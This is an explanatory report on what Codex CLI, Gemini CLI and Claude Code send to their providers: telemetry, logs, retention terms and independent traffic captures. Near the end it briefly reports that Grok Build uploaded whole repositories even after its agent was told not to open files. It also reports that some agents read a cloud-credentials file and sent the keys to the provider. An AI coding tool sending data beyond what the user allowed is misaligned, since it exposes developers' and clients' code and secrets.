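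### Feedback and its logs

OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes `/feedback` as a way to send logs to the people who maintain Codex. According to the January notes, Codex sends nothing until the user runs the command and confirms. The report contains a category and an optional note. If the user separately agrees to attach logs, Codex adds the most recent logs for the session, up to about 4 MiB.

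The size limit provides little protection, so what the user shares depends mainly on the choice to attach logs. At roughly four characters per token, 4 MiB of text is about a million tokens. The four requests in the `auth.ts` example sent about 44,800 tokens in total, including the repeats. If the logs record prompts and tool output, an entire working session could fit within the limit.

OpenAI's feedback code shows that the upload goes to Sentry, the outside company that also receives Claude Code's error reports. OpenAI's *Commit graph* describes a later change to read the logs from a local database instead of the program's memory, which became the fallback. The query covers the session being reported and any entries from the same running process that belong to no session. This should keep work from other sessions out of the report.

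In March 2026 OpenAI added diagnostics to the command. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) says that these collect the literal values of environment variables, without trimming or sanitising them. Codex displays the diagnostics in the terminal and attaches them only if the user includes logs. Environment variables often hold API keys, and the address of a corporate proxy can contain a user name and password, so users have good reason to read the diagnostics before confirming.

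Setting `enabled = false` under `[feedback]` makes Codex reject all feedback submissions from that machine. An employer may prefer to set this centrally, as with the analytics switch.

### Files on the developer's machine

Codex keeps its local state in `~/.codex`, or in another folder if the user sets `CODEX_HOME`. The folder holds settings, the history file `history.jsonl`, logs and caches. It also holds login credentials in `auth.json`, unless the user has told Codex to store them in the operating system's keychain. A backup of the folder may therefore include a working login along with the transcripts.

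OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* of May 2026 and its Chinese edition, *示例配置*, as of September, both give `save-all` as the default for history. Setting `history.persistence` to `none` stops Codex from writing to `history.jsonl`. If `history.max_bytes` is set, Codex deletes the oldest entries once the file exceeds that size. Unlike Claude Code's clean-up setting, neither option deletes entries by age, so a developer who rarely uses Codex could still have prompts from a year ago in the file.

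Codex also writes session records, which it calls rollout files. OpenAI's *Compare commits* (2026) mentions that these files store a context record for each turn, and tools such as ccusage, which Vaughan describes, read them to calculate what a session cost. The description of `history.persistence` refers only to `history.jsonl`, so changing that setting may not affect rollout files. A developer who wants no local transcript should check for them after changing it.

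By default, Codex writes logs to a folder inside `~/.codex`, and the `log_dir` setting moves them. According to the June reference, setting `log_dir` explicitly also turns on an additional plaintext log of the terminal interface, `codex-tui.log`. This happens even if `log_dir` is set to the default location. Someone who moves the logs to an encrypted disk for safety may therefore unintentionally create a new plaintext log.

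Local records can leave the machine again if the developer turns on Memories, a feature that uses earlier sessions to give Codex background for new ones. It was off by default in June 2026. Each time Codex starts with Memories on, it selects up to 16 sessions from the last 30 days that have been idle for at least six hours, and uses a model to extract points worth remembering. That model normally runs at OpenAI, so text from old sessions can be sent there again, presumably under the new account's terms if the developer has since switched accounts. Setting `memories.generate_memories` to `false` keeps new sessions out of this process.

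The `ignore_default_excludes` setting also affects which secrets can end up in a transcript. Codex passes environment variables to the commands it runs, and a command can print them into the conversation. When the setting is `false`, Codex first removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. This filter was on by default in the May sample configuration but is off by default in the September edition. Either OpenAI changed the default over the summer or it corrected an error in the documentation. In both cases, a developer who relied on the May description should now set the value explicitly.

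### How Codex continues a conversation that the server doesn't store

As the first section described, Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. Before it answers, a reasoning model produces intermediate text in which it works through the task, and it benefits from seeing this text again on the next request. But OpenAI doesn't normally show the text in full, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models, and a server that stores nothing can't look it up.

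OpenAI's solution is to return the reasoning in encrypted form. In the `auth.ts` task, the steps would be:

1. Codex sends the prompt. The model reasons about it and asks to run the tests.
2. The server encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool call.
3. Codex runs the tests, then sends back the conversation, the encrypted block and the test output.
4. The server decrypts the block, and the model continues with its earlier reasoning in view.

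Codex holds the encrypted block between requests but can't read it. Bolin explains that customers with zero data retention therefore lose no quality. OpenAI stores their decryption keys but not their data, so it can decrypt a block only when it has a copy.

The arrangement makes a session harder to audit, because the local record of what Codex sent includes passages that neither the developer nor the employer can read. These passages contain the model's reasoning rather than copies of the developer's files, although reasoning about a file will often quote from it.

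Compaction can also happen on the server. In one of OpenAI's April tests, Codex sent a 23,461-token conversation to a dedicated endpoint and ended up with 6,171 tokens.

When each request is self-contained, OpenAI doesn't need to store the conversation, but it can still keep a copy of each request for other purposes, and customers on standard terms should assume it does.

### Retention by sign-in method

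OpenAI may use content from personal ChatGPT plans (Free, Plus or Pro) to train its models unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. As of 2025, OpenAI kept ordinary chats until the user deleted them and then removed them from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Turning off training did not shorten the time OpenAI kept chats, although it does shorten retention on Anthropic's personal plans.

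How the rule for chats applies to Codex CLI is less clear. The rule is written for users who can find a conversation in a list and delete it, but a local Codex session is stored as files on the developer's disk, and deleting them leaves OpenAI's copy in place. A developer on a personal plan can be fairly confident about the training setting, but shouldn't assume that any particular retention period applies to a terminal session.

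OpenAI's *codex manual* of June 2026 says that OpenAI does not train on Business customers' data by default. Enterprise and Edu plans add controls over retention and storage region, and audit logs that customers can export. Vaughan gives a maximum of 30 days for those logs when developers sign in with ChatGPT. This is how long an employer can retrieve the records, but OpenAI may keep them longer.

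OpenAI doesn't train on data sent with an API key unless the organisation that issued the key opts in. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts and replies, and OpenAI uses them to detect breaches of its usage policies. They are separate from stored conversations, which Codex doesn't use, so an organisation that wants its content left out of the logs needs an agreement with OpenAI.

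| Sign-in | Training on content | Standard retention |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT plan | Yes, unless the user turns it off | For chats, until deletion and up to 30 days more; unclear for local Codex sessions |
| ChatGPT Business | No, by default | Set by OpenAI's business terms |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | No, by default | Set by the workspace's administrators |
| API key | No, unless the organisation opts in | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |

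A company whose developers sign in through an Enterprise workspace may also run overnight `codex exec` jobs with an API key. Vaughan points out that those sessions don't appear in the audit logs, and the ChatGPT workspace's administrators may not control their retention period.

### The New York Times preservation order

Retention periods like these generally include an exception for legal obligations. In 2025 a court overrode the periods for most of OpenAI's customers.

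The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, in federal court in Manhattan. The Times and other publishers argued that conversations users had deleted might contain evidence, for instance of people using ChatGPT to read articles without paying. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

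OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in late June. Meanwhile, OpenAI said it would store the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it, to meet its legal obligations.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (later renamed Business), and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who had such an agreement and used it.

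The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because they had no stored logs to preserve. Enterprise customers did have stored data, but the court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order did not cover them. Although both exemptions worked in 2025, a court in another case could decide to include Enterprise customers. An Enterprise contract is therefore weaker protection against this risk than an arrangement under which OpenAI never stores the content.

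The obligation to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an order Judge Wang signed on October 9. OpenAI then returned to its standard deletion practices, but it kept the data it had already preserved and still had to preserve data from accounts the publishers had identified.

Codex CLI came out in April 2025, about a month before the first order, so the order covered some of its earliest users. Suppose a developer ran the `auth.ts` session on June 2, 2025, with an ordinary API key. Under the standard terms, OpenAI would have deleted the abuse-monitoring logs by July 2. The order required OpenAI to keep any output logs from the session past that date, and the end of the obligation in September did not by itself allow OpenAI to delete them. If the developer had run the same session on October 2, the logs would have expired by November 1, unless the publishers had identified the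 account.

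## Gemini CLI: usage statistics and terms that depend on the sign-in method

Since June 18, 2026, Google has refused sign-ins to Gemini CLI from personal Google accounts. Individuals can still use an API key, and companies can also use a licence for Gemini Code Assist, the coding service behind the Google-account sign-in. How Google treats a developer's code depends almost entirely on the sign-in method. Google may train models on code sent with one kind of key and let people read it, but promises to do neither with another kind.

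### What Google shut down in June 2026

Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that the shutdown covered subscribers to Google's paid consumer plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, as well as users of the free Code Assist plan. Lyalin and Mullen promised that companies with a Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licence would get the latest models and further updates.

*Gemini CLI review*, from the small review site Brethof AI, covers version 0.64.0 and dates its facts to October 15, 2026. It reports that a free key from AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, still works but has a small allowance. A single test task used up the day's quota for Google's Flash model.

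The free key has weaker privacy terms than the free account had. Users of the free account could opt out of letting Google train on their code, but Google's terms for free keys don't offer that choice. A hobbyist who switched from the account to a free key in June lost the opt-out, and may not have noticed because the program hadn't changed.

Google steers individuals towards Antigravity CLI instead. FOSS Force points out that it is proprietary, so outsiders can't check its source code as they can with Gemini CLI. By June 2026, Antigravity users were arguing about how to opt out of data use. In the forum thread *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a user who had installed the Antigravity editor could find a switch for telemetry but none for model training. Another user replied that the telemetry switch was the training opt-out. A sceptic answered that nothing in the terms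 of use confirmed this.

The shutdown announcement doesn't mention the data Google had already collected from individuals. Under the old privacy notice, Google could keep the copies it made for human reviewers for up to 18 months. If that period started on the day of the session, Google could keep copies from June 17, 2026, the last full day of service, until December 17, 2027. Former users will have trouble finding the old privacy notice because Google has put the shutdown announcement at its address.

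### The terms for each sign-in method

Most of the table below comes from two versions of Google's terms page. *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice*, from November 2025, covers data collection and training for most sign-in methods. *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices*, from August 2026, mainly lists which legal documents apply. *Gemini CLI の無料利用でも Google の ML モデルの改善に使用されなくする* (大栗, 2025), a post on the blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, reproduces the privacy notice for the individual plan as the program displayed it in August 2025.

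| Sign-in | Prompts and code collected | Model training | Human review | Retention | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google account, Code Assist for individuals (ended June 2026) | Yes | Yes, unless the user opted out | Yes | Up to 18 months for reviewers' copies; no period given for the rest | `/privacy`, then "No" |
| Google account, AI Pro or Ultra (ended June 2026) | Under Google's general Privacy Policy | Not stated for Gemini CLI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
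| Google account, Code Assist Standard or Enterprise | No, according to Google | No | None described | None stated | Not needed for content |
| Gemini API key, unpaid | Yes | Yes | Yes | None stated | None for content |
| Gemini API key, paid | Logged to detect misuse | No | Not stated | "A limited period" | None described for the misuse logs |
| Vertex AI key | No, according to Google | No | None described | None stated | Not needed for content |

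All six rows also send usage statistics, which users can turn off separately.

When Google says it does not collect an Enterprise customer's prompts, it presumably means that it doesn't keep them for its own purposes, since its servers still receive them. A company that needs a firm commitment on storage has to arrange zero data retention with Google Cloud.

Google's two statements about paid API keys conflict even on that reading. In the first answer of the November 2025 FAQ, Google said it did not collect prompts, answers or related code from paying users. In the second answer, it said it logged their prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and meet legal requirements. The second statement is more specific, so it is reasonable for paying customers to assume that Google stores their sessions for a while. Google gave no number of days in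 the FAQ, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both give 30 days for comparable accounts.

The September 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini Code Assist Standard 和 Enterprise 如何使用您的数据* states that Google doesn't train on enterprise customers' prompts or responses. It also describes code customisation, an optional feature in which Google stores an organisation's private code to tailor suggestions to it. A company that turns this on gives Google far more of its code than a terminal session would send.

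The terms for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers were the least clear. Shortly after the launch, one user concluded online that Google didn't train on anything paid for, and a subscriber then asked whether Google treated a $250-a-month plan as personal and trained on its data. The November 2025 page had no entry for these subscribers. In August 2026, two months after ending their access, Google listed them under its consumer terms and general Privacy Policy. A consumer subscription therefore never included the confidentiality terms that came with a paid API key.

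For an unpaid API key, Google's terms allow human reviewers to read prompts and responses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Google's promise to disconnect the data from the user's account, API key and Cloud project before reviewers see it. The text itself stays the same, so if a prompt includes an `auth.ts` file with a copyright line naming the client, the reviewer can read the client's name. Google warns users not to submit confidential information under these terms, which rules out most commercial code. When PhilipeRuiz asked on Google Cloud's community forum how to opt out, the person who replied believed there was no publicly available way.

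As of August 2026, if a Google account had both a consumer plan and an active Standard or Enterprise subscription, the business terms covered all of its Code Assist use. This is safer for employers than the arrangement with Claude Code or Codex, but it doesn't protect them if a developer uses a second Google account or a free API key.

In August 2025, 大栗 also found a free way to sign in under business terms. Developers working in Cloud Shell, Google's browser-based terminal, could use their Cloud Shell credentials, and he lists the Vertex AI notice as the one that applied.

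### Usage statistics and "telemetry"

Gemini CLI has one setting for usage data sent to Google and another for OTel export, and Google has used the word "telemetry" for both.

The `privacy.usageStatisticsEnabled` setting controls whether Gemini CLI sends usage statistics to Google. It was on by default in the January 2026 version of Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration*, and Brethof AI reports the same default in October. Google describes the data as anonymous and gives the commands run and performance metrics as examples. In its June 2025 launch documentation, Google said the statistics excluded names, email addresses, API keys, the content of prompts and responses, and the content of any file that the program read or wrote. For the `auth.ts` task, the statistics could therefore show how long a request took, but not the prompt or any of the code.

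The setting that turns off usage statistics was named `usageStatisticsEnabled` in June 2025. Google later moved it into a group called `privacy`, so older guides give a different line for the settings file. An employer can set a default for everyone on a machine through a separate file, which on Linux is `/etc/gemini-cli/system-defaults.json`, according to the August 2026 version of Google's configuration page. Since this file holds only defaults, a developer's own settings can presumably override it.

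The OTel setting is `telemetry.enabled`. The table compares the two, using the May 2026 version of Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* for the right-hand column.

| | `privacy.usageStatisticsEnabled` | `telemetry.enabled` |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off |
| Recipient | Google | A collector on the developer's machine, unless the customer chooses another |
| Prompt text | Left out, according to the launch documentation | Included, unless `logPrompts` is set to `false` |
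| Identity | Anonymous, according to Google | The user's email address, if signed in |

Gemini CLI can report usage statistics to Google even when its "telemetry" setting is off, as it is by default, so a developer who checks only that setting could wrongly conclude that nothing is sent. A more serious mistake for an employer is to turn on OTel export expecting only anonymous counts, because the export also includes prompts labelled with email addresses.

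Google can also receive OTel data. If the customer sets the target to `gcp`, Gemini CLI sends the records to the customer's own Google Cloud project, where Google hosts them on the customer's behalf. Usage statistics, by contrast, are data Google collects for itself.

Neither setting affects the User-Agent header, a standard web label that Gemini CLI attaches to its model requests. The header gives the program's version, the model, the operating system, the processor type and where the developer is working, such as a plain terminal or VS Code. Google documents it as a way for customers to tell their own traffic apart. Google also receives these details, even from developers who have turned off every optional report.

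### The 2025 dispute over the opt-out

When Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025, it wasn't clear whether users of the free plan could opt out of training. On Hacker News, a commenter named ipsum2 quoted the privacy notice for individuals and warned that the program would send all of a user's code to Google. A Google employee from another team replied that users could opt out, but ipsum2 answered that the opt-out instructions covered only VS Code and IntelliJ. One commenter who identified as a lawyer said they were confused.

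Another user then found the launch documentation on usage statistics, in which Google promised not to log prompts or file contents. ipsum2 thought this directly contradicted the privacy notice. Both statements could have been true, because they concerned different data. The notice covered the inference traffic that Google received and kept, while the promise covered the usage reports that the program sent separately.

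Google removed that distinction when it tried to clarify the documentation. The first change, *Add tos and privacy links docs for clarity*, created a page that matched each sign-in method to its terms. For personal accounts, the page mentioned an opt-out from "Usage Statistics data" but didn't discuss training. The second change, *Update docs and add faq section*, added two questions and answers. The first was about whether Google trained on users' code, and the answer for personal accounts was "Yes", with no mention of an opt-out. In the second, Google said the usage-statistics setting was the single control for all optional data collection and, on personal accounts, also covered the user's prompts and answers.

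"Usage statistics" now had two meanings, one in the configuration documentation that excluded prompts and one in the FAQ that included them. In the Hacker News thread, Gemini CLI team member fhinkel confirmed the broader meaning and said they had no idea why the legal department insisted on "statistics" rather than "data".

Readers disagreed about whether users of the free plan could keep their prompts out of training. One concluded from the FAQ that they couldn't, but hoped to be mistaken. Another thought the setting might prevent training, but noticed that the first answer referred to "prompts, answers, and related code" and the second only to prompts and answers. Under that wording, Google could stop using a developer's question about `auth.ts` but keep using the code in the file. That reading is unlikely, because Gemini CLI sends a file's contents to the model as part of the prompt, but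 the question was reasonable because one answer lists code separately.

Some of the distrust concerned opt-outs in general. One commenter claimed that Google had admitted in court to training on user data after people opted out, because an opt-out applied to only one part of the company. Another replied that the testimony was about public web pages, not data that users had sent to Google.

Google added an opt-out to Gemini CLI itself in version 0.1.6 on June 28, 2025, according to 大栗. The `/privacy` command displayed the notice for individuals and let the user choose whether Google could use the data to develop and improve its products. The choice applied separately to each environment, so someone who had already opted out in VS Code had to opt out again in the terminal. When toni_petrov, in *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, asked on Google's developer forum whether Google trained on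 the free tier, the reply from Google listed everything the company collected but did not mention the new command.

The `/privacy` command also left users with two controls. In the FAQ, Google called the usage-statistics setting the *single* control, but that setting is a line in a local file, while the answer to `/privacy` seems to have been stored with the user's account. When 大栗 ran the command from a work account without a Code Assist licence, the program failed to load the "Opt-in settings" because the account had no current tier, which suggests a lookup on Google's servers. Google never explained what happened if the two controls were set differently, so a cautious user of the free plan would have changed both.

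Google next rewrote the FAQ in *Update Terms of Service and Privacy Notice for clarity*. It replaced labels such as "Auth method 2a" with the names of the plans, but the second answer still omitted code. A user of Google's developer forum then laid out the gaps in a table, with a row for each sign-in method, and asked:

- whether the "Yes" on training described a default that users could change or a fixed rule;
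- whether opting out stopped all collection, whatever the sign-in method;
- whether Google went on collecting code after a user had opted out.

The first reply recommended reading the privacy documents that had prompted the questions. The second referred the user to GitHub, where the questions were filed as issue 3851.

By November 2025 Google had added two phrases to the FAQ. The list of answers on training now began "By default (if you have not opted out)", and the description of the setting referred to prompts and answers "including code". These additions answer the first and third questions in nearly the user's own words, so the issue probably prompted them. The answer to the second question was no. Google stated that if a user with an unpaid API key disabled the setting, it would handle the data under its terms for unpaid services, which allow it to use prompts and responses to improve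 its products and machine-learning technology.

Google also changed the FAQ's wording about work accounts. Earlier versions grouped "Workspace" users, whose employers pay Google for email and documents, with Code Assist licence holders, and Google promised not to collect their prompts. A Hacker News user asked whether a Workspace login was enough, because the heading mentioned Workspace but the text below it mentioned only Code Assist. By November Google had removed the word "Workspace". The earlier promise may never have applied to Workspace users without a Code Assist licence.

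### From the FAQ to a list of links

The August 2026 page has no FAQ. It lists the terms of service and privacy notice for each sign-in method and links to the opt-out instructions. Google no longer explains there whether it trains on a user's code or whether the opt-out covers prompts, and it no longer mentions there that it logs the prompts of paying API customers.

The June shutdown doesn't fully explain the removal, because a modified copy of Gemini CLI published by May 2026 already contained Google's shorter page. Google has given no reason. One argument for the shorter version is that an FAQ paraphrasing several contracts can contradict them, as the earlier one did over paid API keys, and only the contracts bind Google. The new page also separates the program's open-source licence from the terms of the service it connects to, which early users confused.

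But readers now have to work out the answers from several long legal documents, and the FAQ existed because users, including a lawyer, had tried that and failed. Its removal matters most for people with unpaid API keys, the remaining group whose code Google may use for training, because that fact is no longer on the page they are most likely to consult. The page was also out of date in August, since it still described how a new user with a Google account would sign up for the individual plan.

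Google added a warning that using third-party software to connect directly to the services behind Gemini CLI violates its terms and can lead to the loss of the account. It gives the example of using OpenClaw, a separate agent program, to sign in with Gemini CLI's credentials. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone publish a version of Gemini CLI without usage statistics. It is less clear whether a licence holder may sign in to Code Assist with such a version. Changing the usage statistics setting does not put the account at risk.

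### One prompt with two API keys

Suppose a developer using the default settings runs the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" twice on September 1, 2026, first with an unpaid Gemini API key and then with a Vertex AI key. `auth.test.ts` contains a real customer's name and email address as sample data.

Both times, Gemini CLI sends Google the same prompt, test output and files, including the customer's details, along with usage statistics.

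With the unpaid key, Google may use all of that content to improve its products and train its models. A reviewer may read the file after Google has removed the link to the developer's account, but the customer's name and address are still in it. Google doesn't say when it will delete the content, so the developer can't tell the customer when the details will be deleted. With the Vertex AI key, Google Cloud's terms apply. In November 2025, Google said that it treated this content as confidential, did not collect it and did not train on it.

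Turning off usage statistics before both runs would stop the anonymous reports but change nothing else. The person with the unpaid key has the most reason to look for an opt-out but benefits least from this one. To keep the file out of training, the developer has to use a different key.

A developer can also easily use the wrong key. Unpaid and paid Gemini keys are the same kind of credential, and the terms depend on whether the account behind the key pays for its use. The developer supplies the key in an environment variable, which Gemini CLI can load from a `.env` file. A free key that someone left in a project's `.env` file while trying out the program could therefore put a company's code under the unpaid terms.

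## Independent checks of what the three tools transmit

Outsiders have checked Claude Code much more thoroughly than Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The telemetry records they captured and published contain no code or file paths, as Anthropic promises. But the captures also show telemetry going to Datadog, a company Anthropic's documentation doesn't name. People who read the source code also found a few fields that seem to break Anthropic's promise. For Codex and Gemini CLI, the most detailed traffic study dates from 2025, before OpenAI added the metrics that Codex sends today.

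### Reading code and capturing traffic

Source code shows what a program could send, even in rare situations such as a crash, but not what a particular copy did send, which can depend on flags the provider sets on its own servers. A company's name in the code is even weaker evidence that data was sent to that company. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, found more than 120 companies named in Claude Code's source, but a company can appear there just because the program tidies up the output of that company's product.

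A traffic capture records what leaves the machine. Because the traffic is encrypted, the analyst usually routes it through a proxy that decrypts each request, saves a copy and passes it on. A capture proves that the recorded data left the machine during that session, but it can't prove that other data never leaves or show what the company does with the data it receives.

Captures can also miss data. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes an attempt to read data from Claude Code 2.1.39 just before the program encrypted it. A 60-second recording contained telemetry but no prompts, because nobody had submitted a message during that minute. eunomia-dev discovered this only after concluding that prompts took a separate route and looking for it.

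An analyst can also record a request correctly but misread it. *Peeking Under the Hood with Claude Code*, published by Speedscale, which sells a traffic-recording tool, says that Claude Code rewrites the user's prompt into a longer one. The longer text was probably the main agent's instructions to a built-in helper agent called Explore, since it begins "Explore this Go repository" and a telemetry record from the same test names that helper.

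### How Claude Code's source became readable

OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their tools, but Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a packaged program, which outsiders can search and partly decompile. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that on March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found a source map in version 2.1.88 on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. A source map is a debugging file that links packaged code to the original. TechSpot reported that the file was 59.8 MB and let people reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* adds that the file pointed to a downloadable archive of the code. Copies were on GitHub within hours.

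Anthropic confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026), attributing it to human error in packaging the release and saying that the leak exposed no customer data. A bug in Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, was initially suspected, but Bun's creator said the bug affected a development server that Claude Code doesn't use (AkitaOnRails, 2026). AkitaOnRails's own explanation, that someone forgot to exclude map files from the package, is plausible but more specific than Anthropic's statement. BeyondMachines, citing community analysis, mentions a similar exposure in February 2025.

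Anthropic's confirmation shows that the code was real, but many people worked from copies on GitHub, which anyone could have altered. The code also comes from a single version of a program that changes quickly.

### The same tasks with each tool

*What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports tests of seven coding agents that Pye ran for the company Chaser Systems between July and September 2025. Each agent started with a small Flappy Bird game in Python and had to add a leaderboard, commit the change, run the tests and upload the report to a file-sharing site. Pye also asked each agent to list the contents of a file of Amazon cloud credentials. Some programs ignored proxy settings, so Pye ran the agents in a sandbox that could reach the internet only through the proxy.

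| | Codex CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | Claude Code 1.0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry with default settings | Little beyond a session ID and version number in the request headers | 8 requests to `play.googleapis.com` | Almost 1,000 requests to `statsig.anthropic.com`, 2.4 MB in total |
| Response when asked for the credentials file | Read it without asking for confirmation | Refused | Read it on most runs after one confirmation |

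The last row concerns inference traffic, so an agent that read the file also sent the keys to the provider.

The Codex result comes from a single source, Pye's test, and is out of date. Pye found that Codex 0.9.0 contacted only `api.openai.com`, but OpenAI has since added the metrics and analytics events described earlier.

The Gemini CLI result also comes from a single source. It is consistent with Google's statement that its usage statistics exclude prompts and file contents. Pye published about half the fields of one event, including the name of the tool (`write_file`), a timestamp and an identifier for the installation. The event contained no name or email address, but the identifier lets Google link events from the same installation, so the term "anonymous" is not fully accurate.

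Most of Claude Code's requests to the model were between 200 and 300 KB. Pye also found requests that the developer hadn't asked for, in which Claude Code sent commands and their output to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example to work out which files a command had displayed. Rakutko, in *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, later counted 40 types of background request in the code, though many run only with particular features. Rakutko's count reproduces Pye's finding that these requests exist. The four-request `auth.ts` example in the first section leaves them out, so a real session sends more than the totals given there.

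### Files the model did not read

After the leak, Notebookcheck quoted a researcher known as Antlers, who warned that Claude Code uploads every file it looks at to Anthropic. That is correct for a direct connection, though how long Anthropic keeps the copy depends on the retention terms. Notebookcheck went further and described a complete mirroring of the developer's working environment, but the traffic captures don't support that claim.

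The best test of that claim came from a scandal over a different tool, xAI's Grok Build. In July 2026 a researcher called cereblab found that it was uploading whole repositories with their full history, according to Live in the Future's *27,800×*. cereblab put a marked file in the test repository and told the agent not to open any files. The agent obeyed, but Grok Build still uploaded the marked file. In one test it sent 5.1 GiB to storage, while the requests to the model totaled 192 KB.

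cereblab ran similar captures on the other tools and found no repository upload from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but a usage quota stopped its realistic test before the end. This account is secondhand. Pye's captures a year earlier also showed Claude Code and Codex sending the results of tool calls, with no separate upload of the repository, so the finding is reproduced for those two tools. For Gemini CLI, Pye's is the only completed session.

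In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna captured a web page fetch by Claude Code 2.1.168 and found that the program retrieved the page directly from the developer's machine. It can therefore reach an internal wiki that Anthropic's servers can't. Rakutko's list of background requests includes one that sends up to 100,000 characters of a fetched page to a model. If a developer approves a fetch from the wiki, Anthropic can receive the page's text as well as the hostname.

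### Academic studies

Related academic work from 2025 and 2026 does not measure the three tools' telemetry. *XOXO* (2025) intercepted the traffic of coding assistants to recover prompts and model settings for research on attacks. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) scores assistants against privacy criteria that a panel of experts reviewed, such as whether the provider has a clear policy on where it stores data.

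*Impossible to hide secret* (2026) classifies complaints that users posted online about AI coding tools. Uncontrolled telemetry accounts for 3.1 per cent of the privacy issues, but that figure reflects what users noticed and chose to post about, which may have little to do with what the tools send. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, including all three tools, but focuses mainly on their architecture. According to its acknowledgments, Claude Code helped analyse the code.

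### Statsig and Datadog

Judging by the captures, Anthropic probably moved Claude Code off Statsig around the start of 2026. Speedscale recorded version 2.0.75 sending events to `statsig.anthropic.com` on December 29, 2025, almost four months after OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig. Speedscale suspects that this address, which belongs to Anthropic, forwarded the events to Statsig. The four endpoints that eunomia-dev listed in February 2026 don't include it. Anthropic may have run the old and new systems together for a while, because Speedscale also saw events going to the `api.anthropic.com` address that eunomia-dev later recorded.

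Speedscale, eunomia-dev and McCanna each recorded Claude Code sending telemetry to Datadog, in versions from 2.0.75 to 2.1.168. *Intercepting Claude Code CLI for Fun and More Fun*, by ironblue, recorded the same. Rakutko, who read the code, reports that a feature flag keeps Datadog off by default. Both findings can be right because Anthropic can turn the flag on from its servers, and presumably had done so for the people who captured the traffic. Two developers with the same version of Claude Code may therefore send data to different companies.

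The Datadog record that Speedscale published contains a session ID, the model, the terminal program, token counts and the cost of the request ($0.001559). Speedscale says the records have tags for the user, but the tag it shows labels the user only as "external", which presumably means someone outside Anthropic. Rakutko counts about 44 types of event that can go to Datadog, while *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis*, a set of notes on version 2.1.88, gives 64.

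ironblue used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Claude Code still contacted Datadog. This supports the earlier warning about company gateways.

### Testing the promise about code and file paths

Pye published the record of a successful call to `LS`, a tool that lists the files in a directory. The record includes the tool's name, the duration (6 milliseconds) and identifiers for the account and organisation, but no directory. Speedscale's records likewise contain no code or paths.

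The source analyses cover many more records than these few. Rakutko counted 838 event types in Claude Code. In the table, "reproduced" means that at least two analysts found the same thing.

| What Claude Code's telemetry includes | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Account, organisation and session identifiers | Pye, Speedscale, source of 2.1.88 | Reproduced |
| Shortened hash of the repository's address | Rakutko, *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* | Reproduced in the code, not in traffic |
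| First word of each shell command | Rakutko | Single-source |
| Addresses of MCP servers and custom gateways | Rakutko | Single-source |
| Extensions of files named in commands such as `rm` and `cat` | *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* | Single-source |
| Whether a prompt contains swearing or complaints | Rakutko | Single-source |
| Shortened tool inputs, by default | *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis*; Rakutko describes content logging as opt-in | Disputed |

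Rakutko's claim that Claude Code sends the first word of a command conflicts most clearly with what Anthropic says. For `npm test`, that word is only `npm`, but in Rakutko's example, `./deploy-prod.sh`, it is both a file path and a shell command. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its metrics contain neither. Anthropic may have changed the program since the spring, or Rakutko may have misread the code. Capturing that event would settle whether Claude Code sends the word.

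Error messages in the telemetry may also contain paths. Rakutko found that Claude Code replaces most of these messages with safe labels but allows up to 2,000 characters of a validation error and sets no limit on errors from the model's interface. Separate error reports seem safer than the earlier section could establish, because the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, says that Claude Code removes file paths, email addresses and known kinds of secret from the reports before sending them.

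Rakutko also describes a safeguard in the code. A programmer who wants to add text to an event must first label it with a type whose name, in capitals, is a statement that they have verified the text isn't code or a file path. This makes careless mistakes less likely, but the compiler checks only that the label is there, so the safeguard depends on the programmer being right.

According to Rakutko, Claude Code sends the first 16 characters of a hash of each file path, and does the same for the repository's address. A hash function turns text into a code that nobody can directly reverse, but the same text always produces the same code, so anyone with a list of possible addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Sixteen hexadecimal characters allow 2⁶⁴ values (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), so even a list of a billion addresses would almost never produce a false match.

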